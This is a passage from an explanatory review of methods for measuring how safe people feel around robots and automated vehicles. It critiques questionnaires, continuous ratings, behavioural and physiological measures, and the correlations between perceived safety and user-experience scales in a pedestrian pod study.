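| Affective states | 9 | Feeling nervous, anxious, stressed |
| Physical vulnerability | 7 | Exposure to physical injury, how severe an injury might be, how likely the robot is to cause pain |
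| Ominousness | 3 | How menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot is |
| Cognitive readiness | 3 | Being alert, vigilant, cautious |

Scores on the four groups of questions correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.81, so people who found a robot menacing usually expected injury as well. Molan and colleagues therefore chose a bifactor model, in which every answer reflects a general factor, perceived danger, plus one of four specific factors that account for what the general factor doesn't explain. Researchers can average all 12 questions into one score or use any of the four groups separately.

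One of the questions the researchers dropped was "How dangerous was the robot?" The final scale still covers both parts of the engineering definition of risk, with one question about the likelihood of pain and another about the severity of injury. But only three of the 12 questions concern physical harm, while six concern how nervous or alert the rater feels. Someone who expects no injury could still get a fairly high total, so researchers measuring expected harm should report the physical vulnerability score separately.

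In the second experiment, 159 new people watched four new videos, including one of a robot arm bringing food to someone's mouth on a fork. The researchers compared three models of the answers using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and 2 points is a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The bifactor model scored 5154.5, the model with four correlated factors scored 5176.0, and the single-factor model scored 5473.3. The answers therefore do not all measure exactly the same thing, though the general factor accounted for about 86% of the variation in total scores.

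The third experiment used the AIC to compare how well the danger scale and the Godspeed safety scale predicted people's rankings of three robots. For rankings by danger, the danger scale scored 511.1 and the Godspeed scale 607.4 (lower is better). For rankings by safety, the scores were 600.4 and 732.3. The danger scale clearly did better both times, but the comparison was uneven. The danger scale had 12 questions and the Godspeed scale only three word pairs, and longer scales are usually more precise. The danger questions also asked raters to imagine being the person in the video, while the Godspeed form asked about their own emotional state, and a viewer at home may be relaxed while watching a robot throw somebody out of a chair. In addition, all three videos were among the four that the researchers had used to choose the danger questions. A fairer test would use new videos and compare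 the three danger questions about feelings with the three Godspeed pairs.

In the fourth experiment, with the walking robot and the screwdriver, danger ratings were 0.28 higher at the faster walking speed (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.51). The scale can therefore detect a difference between two quite mild real encounters, though the true difference could be tiny. The robot also dropped the screwdriver faster when it walked faster, so walking speed may not be the whole cause. Nobody filled in the Godspeed scale, so this experiment can't show whether the danger scale is the more sensitive of the two in person.

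Danger ratings also depend on what people think of robots in general. Across the four online samples, the correlation between negative attitudes to robots and perceived danger ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. People who dislike robots would rate any robot as more dangerous, so a difference in scores between studies may come from the participants rather than the robots.

The danger scale scores 100% in the HRI Scale Database, compared with 46% for the questionnaire by Kamide and colleagues. Two of the scale's developers work at George Mason University, which hosts the database, but the difference is mostly deserved because the developers ran the analyses listed on the checklist. The checklist covers how carefully a scale was developed and how fully that work was reported, so a perfect score does not mean that the scale predicts how people behave around robots outside a study.

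### Ratings during the encounter

A questionnaire gives one score for a whole encounter, after it has ended. A pedestrian who was uneasy as a pod approached but at ease once it slowed down would have to remember both feelings and combine them into one rating. Figalova and colleagues therefore recommend continuous ratings. Researchers have had people use sliders, pressure sensors, rotary bars and handheld controls to report how safe they feel from moment to moment.

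In a driving simulator with merging traffic, He and colleagues had participants press a sensor to show continuously how much risk they felt, then give a spoken rating after each event. The peak of the continuous rating correlated strongly with the spoken rating, which suggests that people who rate an encounter afterwards mostly report its worst moment. If so, a questionnaire would not distinguish one second of unease from ten seconds at the same level, but a pressure sensor would.

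Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a simpler device, a button. They showed people automated vehicles with various external interfaces and had them hold down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In another study, which used a similar handheld button, pedestrians felt safe for longer when the vehicle had an external interface. Researchers can match each press and release to the vehicle's distance and speed, so the method is useful for finding when people change their minds. But the key records only yes or no, and it measures willingness to cross as much as a feeling of safety.

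All these devices give people a second task. In the mock living room with the comfort slider, the researchers had to discard the data from three quarters of the participants. A continuous rating also doesn't show why it changed. A driver who presses harder on the sensor when the car brakes may expect a crash or may just dislike the jolt, and the researcher has to ask which.

### Distance, crossing time and other behaviour

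People may act cautiously without reporting any fear, so researchers also observe what they do. The most common measure is the distance someone keeps from a robot. It builds on the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. Researchers usually infer that people who let a robot come closer feel safer.

Distance also depends on things other than perceived safety. Rubagotti and colleagues mention an experiment in which extroverts approached a robot more closely than other people did. Someone may also step closer to see what the robot is doing, or step back to let it work. And distance can only reflect perceived safety if people are free to move. In the quiz with the Pepper robot, participants had to stay seated. One said she felt trapped when it approached because she could not back away, which her position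 in the room would not have shown.

For pedestrians, researchers can record crossing time, meaning how long someone waits before stepping into the road or how quickly they cross. This matters in practice because a vehicle is of little use if pedestrians won't cross in front of it. But crossing time is an ambiguous measure of perceived safety. Someone may step out at once because they feel safe or because they are late, and may wait because they are frightened or because they didn't understand the light signal. A questionnaire straight after the crossing could separate these cases, at least for people who know why they waited.

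Inside a vehicle, the equivalent is taking over from the automation. In the merging-traffic simulator, braking was a good indicator of high perceived risk, but it was less informative about drivers who did not brake, who may have felt anything from complete ease to mild worry.

Researchers also track where people look. People who feel safe generally check a robot less often, so frequent glances may indicate unease. But by this measure, the worker described earlier, who feels fine while watching a robot arm closely, would appear to feel unsafe, and a driver who has stopped watching the road out of boredom would appear to feel safe, whether or not they do.

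### Signals from the body

Physical responses are harder to fake than questionnaire answers because people have less deliberate control over them. Researchers record heart rate, breathing, pupil size, activity in the frowning muscle, and skin conductance, which increases when people sweat. Most of these measurements require sensors on the body, and the readings are most reliable when people sit still. Rubagotti and colleagues found many such measurements in studies of factory robots but hardly any in studies of drones, mobile robots or vehicles.

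These signals mainly reflect arousal (how strong an emotion is) and are less informative about valence (whether it is pleasant). Kulić and Croft tried to infer both from the heart rate, skin and frowning muscles of people watching a robot arm. Their first system estimated arousal acceptably but failed on valence because it relied on the frowning muscle. That muscle responds when people look at unpleasant pictures, but it was irrelevant when they watched a robot move. Later models did better, but the researchers fitted them separately to each person, so using such a method on someone new would first require collecting data from them.

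Physiological signals can support practical advice when used alongside ratings. Arai and colleagues measured skin responses while people shared a workspace with an industrial robot, and asked them to rate their fear, surprise, tiredness and discomfort. They concluded that the robot should stay at least 2 metres away and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. Akalin and colleagues cite work by the same group in which people showed physical signs of strain that they did not report. The strain might have been unease that people had not noticed, which is the best reason to take such measurements, but it might also have been mental effort.

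Heart rate in particular is a poor measure of perceived safety. Nonaka and colleagues found that people reported more fear and surprise when a virtual robot moved faster, but their heart rate showed no relationship to its motion. In the merging-traffic simulator, heart rate rose during the events but did not depend on how critical they were. In the quiz with Pepper, participants' average heart rate was highest in the ordinary first round, when they felt safest, and fell as the session went on. Most had never seen a real robot before, so they were probably excited or nervous at the start regardless of what the robot did.

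### Predicting ratings from skin, heart and face

Akalin and colleagues then tested whether a computer could use physical signs to predict how safe the quiz players felt. Participants wore a wristband that recorded skin conductance and the intervals between heartbeats, while a camera filmed their faces. For each person, the researchers labelled each of the five rounds "high" if the person's safety rating was above their own average and "low" if it was below. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to assign labels from examples, to predict the label from short stretches of each recording.

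The better classifier was right 79% of the time with the wristband data. The best result with facial expressions was 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance if the two labels were equally common. The facial classifier recognised 78% of the low ratings, but if half the examples were low, its overall accuracy of 57% means that it recognised only about 36% of the high ones and labelled most examples low. The camera stood in a corner of the room and did not face the participants, so a better view might improve the result.

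The 79% figure needs caution because it describes only the 16 of 27 participants on whom the wristband worked. The researchers dropped the other 11 because their signal quality was too low. A robot that relied on this method would have had no usable data for about two in five participants.

It is also unclear whether the classifier would work on new people. The researchers pooled 1,111 observations from all 16 people and set aside 25% for testing, but they do not report keeping the people in the two sets separate. If they split the observations at random, the test data came from the same people, and even the same rounds, as the training data.

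A random split would have made the task much easier. The researchers calculated the skin and heart measurements over 60-second windows that started one second apart, then averaged them in groups of ten. Each observation therefore covered more than a minute of signal and shared almost a minute of it with the next. With a random split, about nine in ten test observations would have had at least one direct neighbour in the training set. The more accurate classifier finds the most similar training examples and copies their label, so it could have labelled an observation correctly by matching it to its neighbour from the same round, without detecting anything about safety in general. The facial data came in separate ten-second blocks, so a random split would have made less difference to them. This could explain part of the gap between 79% and 57%.

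The order of the rounds is another possible explanation. Everyone played the ordinary quiz first, and it had the highest safety ratings. Heart rate also fell during the session. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the start of the session and label it "high".

The labels were crude because every moment in a round had the same one. In the round with unpredictable behaviour, the half-minute when the robot slept had the same label as the moment it advanced with an alarming sound. Continuous ratings would have given each moment its own label.

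To find out whether a classifier can detect perceived safety from a stranger's skin and heart signals, researchers would have to train it on some people and test it on others, with the rounds in a different order for each person. For a home robot that learns its owner's reactions over months, testing on later sessions with the same person would be enough. Randomly splitting overlapping observations into training and test sets doesn't show how well the classifier would work in either case.

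## Dependability and the other pragmatic qualities

In the Sydney pod study, perceived safety correlated more strongly with dependability than with efficiency, perspicuity, stimulation or novelty, whichever lights the pod had. One explanation is that people feel safe with a machine when they can predict what it will do. Another is that the questionnaires overlap, since both include an item, worded slightly differently, on whether people consider the encounter safe.

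### Four versions of one encounter

Wang and colleagues wanted lights that would suit a street where people stroll and meet friends as well as pass through. In a workshop, they asked ten researchers who often used the street how nature could inspire a vehicle's signals. The workshop led to the three additions to the cyan band. "Glow" was the pulsing blue body. "Wave", the projected waves, imitated the glowing sea that sometimes appears on the local coast. "Step", the lit paving tiles, came from the idea of sea creatures that leave a trail of ink. The cyan band alone was the baseline.

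The pod always stopped about 2 metres away, regardless of its lights. The researchers made the glow blue because a pilot test with four people suggested that the cyan band would be hard to see against a cyan body.

The 25 participants were 20 to 50 years old, and 20 of them used the street often. The researchers asked them to imagine walking there and wanting to go down the street. Each participant met all four designs, in an order balanced across participants, and said what they were thinking as the pod approached. After each encounter, they rated the lights on the UEQ and their perceived safety on the four-pair adaptation of the Godspeed scale. They also rated their emotions on the Self-Assessment Manikin, where people choose drawings of a figure to show how pleasant and how intense a feeling is and how much in control they feel. Sessions ended with an interview and took 52 minutes on average.

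The table gives all the rank correlations that Wang and colleagues found between perceived safety and the UEQ scales.

| UEQ scale | Baseline | Glow | Wave | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependability | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Perspicuity | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Efficiency | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Attractiveness | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Stimulation | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
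| Novelty | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

All twelve correlations between perceived safety and the pragmatic qualities are statistically significant. They range from 0.67 to 0.77 for dependability, from 0.55 to 0.64 for perspicuity and from 0.53 to 0.65 for efficiency. Attractiveness correlates with perceived safety about as strongly as the pragmatic qualities do, while novelty hardly correlates with it at all.

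Dependability is more strongly related to perceived safety than the other two pragmatic qualities are for every design, but the difference is uncertain. For the baseline, the 95% confidence interval for perspicuity (about 0.3 to 0.8) overlaps heavily with the one for dependability (0.5 to 0.9). The results for the four designs are also not independent, because the same 25 people rated them all.

Each correlation compares different people's ratings of the same lights. The pod behaved identically for everyone, whether they called it predictable or unpredictable, so the correlations can't come from differences in how it drove. They come from differences in how people interpreted the encounter or filled in questionnaires.

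Every participant had learned beforehand that the band meant the pod would stop, so their understanding of it probably varied less than ordinary pedestrians' would. If understanding makes people feel safe, the correlation with perspicuity might be higher among people who hadn't seen the slide explaining the band.

### Predictability as a source of perceived safety

The argument for predictability is that a pedestrian who can tell that a pod is about to stop has less reason to fear it than one who has to guess. Roboticists use "legibility" to mean how easily people can work out a machine's intentions from what it does. In *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch divide this into knowing where a robot is going and knowing which path it will take. A pedestrian may know, for example, that the pod is heading for the far end of the street without knowing on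 which side it will pass them. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch studied people and robots whose paths cross to find out which kind of knowledge matters more for a safe and comfortable encounter.

Comments from the Sydney participants fit this explanation. Fourteen of them found the decorated designs reassuring because these reinforced the message that the pod would stop. One said the step design gave them "more confidence in knowing that it's about to stop". The eight who found the glow design assertive often read it instead as a request to move. Participants as a group rated glow lower than the baseline on dependability and perceived safety.

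But people can feel able to predict a machine they have misunderstood. Several participants thought the glowing tiles in step showed the pod's planned path, although the tiles lit up only as the pod rolled over them. Someone relying on that reading would have felt well informed about where the pod was going next, but the lights could not show that.

Experiments that add or remove an external interface give more direct evidence, because the researchers control what people know. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested 32 people in virtual reality and found that perceived safety was lower when vehicles had no interface than when they had either of two kinds, by an average of 0.32 and 0.39 points. Most participants said that the lack of signals made them feel unsafe. Some of the improvement may have come from colour, though. One interface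 projected a green crosswalk, and participants associated green with safety, confidence and comfort. A green light could make people feel better without helping them predict what the vehicle will do.

Confusion seems to lower perceived safety. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is Silent External Human–Machine Interface (eHMI) Enough?*, cite their earlier work on small self-driving vehicles that carry one person through pedestrian areas. Pedestrians tended to perceive danger when they met one and couldn't tell what it was going to do.

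### Motion and signals

People may learn more from a machine's movement than from its lights. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, cite user tests in which people seemed to rely mainly on how an automated truck was moving and perhaps ignored its lights and sounds altogether. In their own experiment, ten workers at a forklift factory in Hamburg stood still while an automated order-picking truck drove towards them at up to 1.6 metres per second. The truck slowed to 0.8 metres per second, flashed an amber light and swerved round them. The researchers tested three versions, called aggressive, medium and calm, which differed in how much room the truck left and how it swerved. Workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened, squeezing harder the more threatened they felt.

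In the real encounters, workers used the trigger in 75% of the aggressive runs, 50% of the medium runs and 20% of the calm ones. Every version included the amber light, so it can't explain the differences. Workers squeezed the trigger most noticeably around the start of the swerve. They said their discomfort came mainly from the sideways distance and the point at which the truck began to turn.

The workers then designed their own paths for the truck in virtual reality. On average, they combined the sideways gap of the medium version with the earlier turn of the calm one. They seem to have preferred a legible path, because an early turn lets the worker see sooner that the truck will go round them, even if it passes no further away. But turning early also moves the truck out of the worker's line sooner, which could also explain the preference. The study had ten participants and tested one kind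 of encounter, so it is only tentative evidence that the timing of a manoeuvre matters separately from its distance.

If movement is the main cue, the Sydney participants may have learned most of what they needed to know from the pod's braking, whichever lights it had. Their dependability ratings would then reflect how they saw the whole encounter, although the researchers meant the UEQ to measure the lights.

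### Evidence against a strong role for predictability

Two other studies fit the explanation less well. In the quiz study by Akalin and colleagues, the robot's unpredictable behaviour lowered perceived safety much less than its failures at the task did, so unreliable performance may matter more to people than surprise.

In the other study, *Enhancing Shuttle–Pedestrian Communication* (2025), 28 people rated an automated shuttle in Linköping, Sweden, first as it was and then in virtual reality with four different external interfaces. One interface displayed the shuttle's destination and a countdown to departure as text. Another showed a pair of eyes that turned sad when a cyclist came too close. The others were a warning sound and a purple light on the ground. Participants used a slider to show how far they agreed that each of nine words, including "predictable", "dangerous", "cooperative"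 and "obstructive", described the vehicle.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in a set of ratings. "Dangerous" lay in the same direction as "obstructive" and "irritating", and in the opposite direction to "cooperative". "Predictable" was at right angles to all of these, which means that how predictable people found the shuttle was almost unrelated to how dangerous they found it. The paper nevertheless concludes that people see the shuttle as safe when they find it predictable. That may be true, but this analysis is evidence against it.

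The average ratings are more mixed. Participants rated the shuttle as less predictable with the eyes than with no interface, but not significantly more dangerous. They rated it as both less predictable and more dangerous with the purple light than with the text. Danger ratings were fairly low throughout, so there was little variation that predictability could explain, and a sample of 28 could easily be too small to detect a moderate link. The study therefore weakens the case for a link between predictability and perceived danger but does not refute it.

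It also raises a problem for the UEQ, whose dependability score averages four word pairs, including those with "obstructive" and "unpredictable" as their negative ends. In Linköping these two words belonged to different dimensions, and "obstructive" was grouped with "dangerous". If people in Sydney answered in the same way, dependability may have correlated with perceived safety partly because some of them felt the pod was in their way, rather than because they couldn't predict it.

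### The same question on two questionnaires

A third dependability pair, not secure / secure, is the more serious problem because the safety scale contains the similar pair unsafe / safe. A participant who has just marked the encounter as safe will probably also mark the lights as secure, which raises the correlation between the two scales regardless of the participant's view of predictability.

To estimate how much one repeated question could contribute, suppose that the four dependability pairs correlate at 0.5 with one another and the four safety pairs at 0.8. These values are realistic because they produce alphas of 0.80 and 0.94, the same as Wang and colleagues reported for the two scales.

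Suppose also that every pair has a variance of 1. The total of four pairs then has a variance of 4 plus 12 times the correlation between pairs, which gives 10 for dependability and 13.6 for safety. The correlation between the two totals is the sum of the 16 correlations between a dependability pair and a safety pair, divided by √(10 × 13.6), or about 11.66.

If everyone answers "secure" and "safe" identically, and the two scales have no other connection, "predictable" correlates with "relaxed" only because "predictable" correlates with "secure" at 0.5 and "safe" correlates with "relaxed" at 0.8. The correlation between "predictable" and "relaxed" is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The 16 correlations add up as follows.

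| Dependability pair | Safety pair | Combinations | Correlation of each | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure | Safe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Secure | The other three | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| The other three | Safe | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The other three | The other three | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| All | All | 16 | | 8.5 |

The scales therefore correlate at 8.5/√136, or about 0.73. This is within the range that Wang and colleagues found, so one repeated question could in principle account for nearly all of the correlation they found.

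The repetition would have to be nearly perfect, though. If the answers to "secure" and "safe" correlate at 0.7, all 16 correlations shrink in proportion and the result is only about 0.51. To produce even the lowest of the four observed correlations, 0.67, the two answers would have to correlate at 0.92. That seems too high, because the safety pairs in this example correlate at only 0.8, even though they're on the same form and describe the same feelings. "Secure" was also about the lights, while the safety scale is mostly about the person. Some people may have read "secure" differently, as the social network users did in Schrepp's example.

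Item overlap probably explains a good part of the correlation but not all of it. The sample is too small for a firmer conclusion. The true correlation could be as low as 0.5, and an agreement of 0.7 between the two answers would be enough to produce a correlation of that size.

Overlap and predictability can also be hard to separate, though the example treats them as rival explanations. Suppose that people notice that the pod is predictable, conclude that it is secure, and relax as a result. The correlations between the pairs would look just like those in the table, even though predictability would have made them feel safe.

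### Scales that do not mention safety

The other two pragmatic scales, perspicuity and efficiency, have no question about security. Averaged over the four designs, perceived safety correlated at 0.61 with perspicuity and 0.58 with efficiency, compared with 0.74 for dependability. So a correlation of about 0.6 can arise in this study without any repeated question. Only the additional 0.15 or so for dependability needs a special explanation, which could be overlapping questions, predictability or chance.

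Perspicuity is plausibly connected to perceived safety, since someone who finds the lights confusing can't use them to predict what the pod will do. The correlation for efficiency is harder to explain. One of the scale's item pairs is slow / fast, and a pedestrian facing a vehicle is unlikely to feel safer because it seems fast. Others, such as cluttered / organized, have little to do with danger. Participants may have been unsure how to rate a light's efficiency and answered from their general impression of the encounter. The scale's alpha of 0.67, the lowest of the six in this study, is consistent with this. If general impressions produced the correlation for efficiency, they probably contributed to the other two.

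Dependability is meant to cover feeling in control, which the Self-Assessment Manikin also measures, using drawings and none of the same words. Perceived safety correlated strongly with the manikin's control rating for the baseline (0.71), but only weakly for the other three designs (0.28, 0.20 and 0.30, none statistically significant). This suggests that feeling in control was not the main link between dependability and perceived safety. However, a single rating is less reliable than a scale of four pairs, which would lower these correlations somewhat.

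### An analysis that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more from the answers to the individual pairs. They could first drop "secure" from one scale and "safe" from the other, then correlate what remains. In the worked example, where the two scales are connected only through those two pairs, the correlation would fall from 0.73 to 0.53. If every dependability pair were equally related to every safety pair, it would fall only to about 0.70. Some correlation would therefore remain under either explanation, and 25 people are far too few to distinguish 0.53 from 0.70.

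A partial correlation would distinguish the two versions of the example more clearly. It estimates how closely two scores would be related among people who gave the same answers to some other question. Here, the analyst would correlate the three remaining dependability pairs with the three remaining safety pairs while holding the answers to "secure" and "safe" constant. The partial correlation should be zero in the first version and about 0.29 in the second. A study would need roughly 100 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29.

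A positive result would show that the repeated question is not the whole explanation, but a general liking for the pod could also produce it. The analyst should therefore examine each pair separately. If predictability is what matters, "predictable" should be more closely linked to "relaxed" and "calm" than "supportive" or "meets expectations" is.

Wang and colleagues can't publish their data for ethical reasons, but they will share it on reasonable request. The data covers 100 encounters, four per person, so it is less informative than data from 100 people would be.

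### Correcting for unreliability

The correction for unreliability, applied earlier to the danger and safety scales, gives for the highest figure for dependability

0.77 / √(0.94 × 0.80) ≈ 0.89.

A correlation of 0.89 would mean that the safety and dependability scales share about 79% of their variance (0.89 squared). If the figure is taken literally, participants who differed in how safe they felt differed in almost the same way in how dependable they found the lights. For this encounter, the second questionnaire would add little to what a researcher had learned from the first.

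The same correction raises the average correlations to about 0.85 for dependability, 0.73 for efficiency and 0.67 for perspicuity. Efficiency overtakes perspicuity because its scale is less reliable and so receives a larger correction. Efficiency is a less plausible source of perceived safety than perspicuity, so its higher correlation is another sign that general impressions influenced the ratings.

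The corrected figures are probably too high. The formula assumes that the errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated, but participants filled in both within minutes of each other, so a passing mood would have affected both. The repeated question makes this worse, because someone who interprets "secure" oddly may interpret "safe" just as oddly. The figures are also imprecise, because dividing both ends of the confidence interval for 0.77 by the same amount gives a range from about 0.6 to just over 1, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

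A correlation this strong suggests that the two scales measure almost the same thing here. It doesn't show whether this is because predictability makes people feel safe, the questions are too alike, or people who liked the pod rated everything highly.

### Other studies with both kinds of rating

Studies that use other questionnaires avoid having the same question in both measures. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) compares an index of how safe people felt around a robot with their opinions of its performance. The strongest correlations were 0.49, with trusting the robot to perform well as the task went on, and 0.53, with agreeing that it had completed its tasks successfully. The two figures come from separate groups of participants with different roles in the experiment. Both statements concern competence rather than predictability, but competence is part of what "dependable" means in ordinary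 speech, and neither statement mentions safety. A correlation of about 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess at how strongly perceived safety and dependability are linked when the questions don't overlap.

Many researchers now use a short version of the UEQ with eight pairs. Its four pragmatic pairs are obstructive / supportive, complicated / easy, inefficient / efficient and confusing / clear. It omits "secure", which removes the overlap with perceived safety, but it also omits "predictable", so researchers can't use it to test the explanation that matters most here.

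In *The Influence of User Personality on Requirements*, Rollwagen (2024) used the short version of the UEQ with 40 people in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. Participants decided whether to cross in front of automated cars and shuttle buses, some of which had a cyan light band. Half of the vehicles didn't stop, so predicting them correctly mattered more than it did in Sydney. After each crossing, participants rated on a four-point scale how safe they had felt. They filled in the UEQ later, after watching vehicles come to a stop, so a passing mood was less likely to affect both sets of ratings. Rollwagen plotted the correlations between the two sets but analysed only their links with personality, the subject of the thesis.

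The light band on the bus had a significant effect on how soon people stepped out, but not on how safe they said they had felt. People gave a rating only when they had crossed, and those who decide to cross have usually satisfied themselves that it is safe. The ratings would therefore miss the uncertainty of anyone who waited because they found a vehicle hard to read. This makes the result weaker evidence against a link between predictability and perceived safety than it seems, even though the band showed when a vehicle was yielding.

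*A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues, 2026) compared a few interface designs in an online study. Viewers watched videos of an automated bus and pressed a key when they felt safe to cross in front of it. The interface that did best, both on this measure and on the short UEQ, was built from the ideas that members of the public had suggested most often. A more inventive one came second on both. Similar questionnaire wording can't explain this agreement, because one measure is a key press. Cumbal and colleagues treat the key press mainly as a sign of how quickly people understood the signal, but note that it also reflects how safe or comfortable they felt. We would expect this result if clear signals make people feel safe sooner, but a ranking of a few designs is weak evidence.

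People can also feel safer for reasons largely unrelated to a machine's predictability. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) compared an industrial robot that adapted to the person working beside it with one that did not. Participants rated the adaptive robot as clearer (2.1 against 1.2 on the UEQ's scale from −3 to +3) and more supportive (0.6 against −0.7), but about equally efficient. One participant felt safer with it because "it is programmed to make me feel safer". That person was relying on the programmer's good intentions. A robot that keeps adjusting its behaviour could even be harder to predict than one that always moves the same way.

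AttrakDiff, another user-experience questionnaire, may be the most promising for separating the explanations. Its pragmatic scale includes the pair unpredictable / predictable but no pair about security or safety. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) used it alongside a perceived safety questionnaire with 18 people in virtual reality. With so few people, a correlation of 0.7 would have a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9, so researchers would need to combine several such studies to estimate how much of the link between perceived safety and dependability remains when only one of the questionnaires asks about safety.

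## Attractiveness and the feeling of safety

In the Sydney pod study, attractiveness correlated with perceived safety at between 0.50 and 0.82, depending on the lights. The UEQ's attractiveness scale measures general liking, so plain lights could score well if people found them pleasant and friendly. The correlations are therefore not clear evidence that beautiful vehicles make people feel safer.

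Two of the attractiveness scale's word pairs are also close in meaning to perceived safety. A pedestrian who feels anxious in front of a pod is unlikely to call its lights pleasant, and a vehicle that seems threatening won't seem friendly. This overlap in meaning alone would produce some correlation, although neither pair repeats a question from the safety scale as directly as "secure" does.

### Liking and pleasant feelings

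Participants in Sydney also rated how pleasant they felt during each encounter. The first three rows of the table give the rank correlations Wang and colleagues found between the three ratings.

| | Baseline | Glow | Wave | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attractiveness and perceived safety | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Pleasant feelings and perceived safety | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
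| Attractiveness and pleasant feelings | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Attractiveness and perceived safety, with pleasant feelings held constant | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

The last row contains partial correlations, which follow from the other three rows. For the baseline, the calculation is

(0.62 − 0.79 × 0.62) / √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.62²)) ≈ 0.27.

Pleasant feelings seem to account for a good part of the link between liking the lights and feeling safer, since the four results in the last row average 0.33, about half the average in the first row. If they explained the whole link, the last row would be close to zero for every design, but it is close to zero only for step, not for glow or wave. With 25 people, each figure could be off by about 0.4 in either direction, and the differences between designs may be chance. The source of the pleasant feelings is also unclear, as participants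 may have arrived in a good mood, enjoyed the lights, or been relieved that the pod stopped.

The correlation between attractiveness and perceived safety was highest for glow, the design that several people took as a request to move. But one participant said that the flashing body made it obvious the pod would stop and that they felt "a little bit more safe". People who took glow as a reassurance rather than a demand had more reason both to like it and to feel safe. Disagreement about what a signal means could therefore produce a high correlation even if nobody cared how the lights looked.

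### Four explanations for the link

Liking a design may make people feel safe with it. This could be a halo effect, in which a general liking for something influences judgements of its separate qualities. Psychologists first studied this effect in judgements of people. Sauer and Sonderegger (2011) describe work in which people considered better-looking strangers more competent and more successful in their jobs.

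The halo effect of attractiveness varies with the trait being judged, however. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, cite a review which found that good looks strongly affected judgements of a person's social skills, had less effect on judgements of intellect, and had none on judgements of integrity. Judging whether a machine will hurt someone is arguably more like judging integrity than social skills, so an attractive vehicle might not seem safer.

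The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues described the affect heuristic. When people judge how risky something is, they often rely on how good or bad they feel about it, which is easier than estimating probabilities. In one experiment, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to judge its risks as lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks. Similarly, a pedestrian who enjoys a pod's lights might judge the pod less likely to hit them.

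Feeling safe could also influence how much people like a design. Being frightened is unpleasant, and people may dislike whatever frightened them. In the theory behind the UEQ, liking depends on the qualities that matter in the situation, and safety surely matters to someone standing in front of a moving vehicle.

A clear signal might raise ratings of both attractiveness and safety without either rating influencing the other. Schrepp, Otten and colleagues (2020), in *What Causes the Dependency between Perceived Aesthetics and Perceived Usability?*, propose a similar explanation for software, based on "visual clarity". A tidy screen looks better and is easier to use. Likewise, a light that clearly shows that a vehicle is stopping may both please and reassure people.

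The last possibility is that the rater's mood affects both ratings. Someone who arrives cheerful may rate both the lights and how safe they feel highly, whatever the pod does.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
| --- | --- |
| Liking makes people feel safe | People feel safer with a better-looking machine that works and behaves in the same way. |
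| Feeling safe makes people like the design | People like a machine more when it behaves less dangerously, even if it looks the same. |
| A clear signal produces both | Both ratings rise when the signal becomes clearer. Better looks that add no clarity leave perceived safety unchanged. |
| The rater's mood produces both | Both ratings rise when researchers cheer people up beforehand, with the same machine. |

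### Cash machines and online shops

The first experiments in this line of research were about usability rather than safety. Tractinsky and colleagues had 132 engineering students rate nine screen layouts for a simulated cash machine, all with the same elements in different arrangements. Each student then did 11 tasks, such as withdrawing money, using a layout that they themselves had rated high, medium or low for beauty. For half the students, the machine was also slower and some buttons didn't work at the first press. The researchers left out eight students who had seen little difference between the best and worst layouts.

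Ratings of beauty and ease of use correlated at 0.66 before the tasks and 0.71 afterwards. Students who found their layout beautiful rated the machine as easier to use after working with it. Delays and faulty buttons had no significant effect on these ratings, even though they raised the average time per task from 23.5 to 37.5 seconds.

Looks therefore seemed to matter more than how well the machine worked, but the design of the experiment weakens this conclusion. Because the researchers chose layouts by the students' own ratings, students with a beautiful layout already expected it to be easier to use (an average of 7.3 out of 10, against 3.6 for those with an ugly one). The researchers adjusted for these expectations statistically, but single-question ratings like these are imprecise, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference.

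Tractinsky and colleagues also asked the students to rate how much information each layout contained. These ratings correlated only weakly with beauty ratings (−0.26), so the students weren't giving their favourite layouts high marks for everything. But this doesn't rule out an effect of halo or mood, because having more information on a screen isn't clearly good or bad.

Hassenzahl and Monk (2010), in *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, argued that researchers had overstated the link between perceived beauty and perceived usability. The 25 correlations they reviewed, from 15 papers, varied widely. They then analysed four data sets and found that beauty was connected with pragmatic quality only through people's overall evaluation of the product, or "goodness". Among people who considered a product equally good, those who found it more beautiful did not find it more practical.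 Hassenzahl and Monk suggest that people who hardly know a product see that it is beautiful, conclude that it is good, and infer that it must also be usable.

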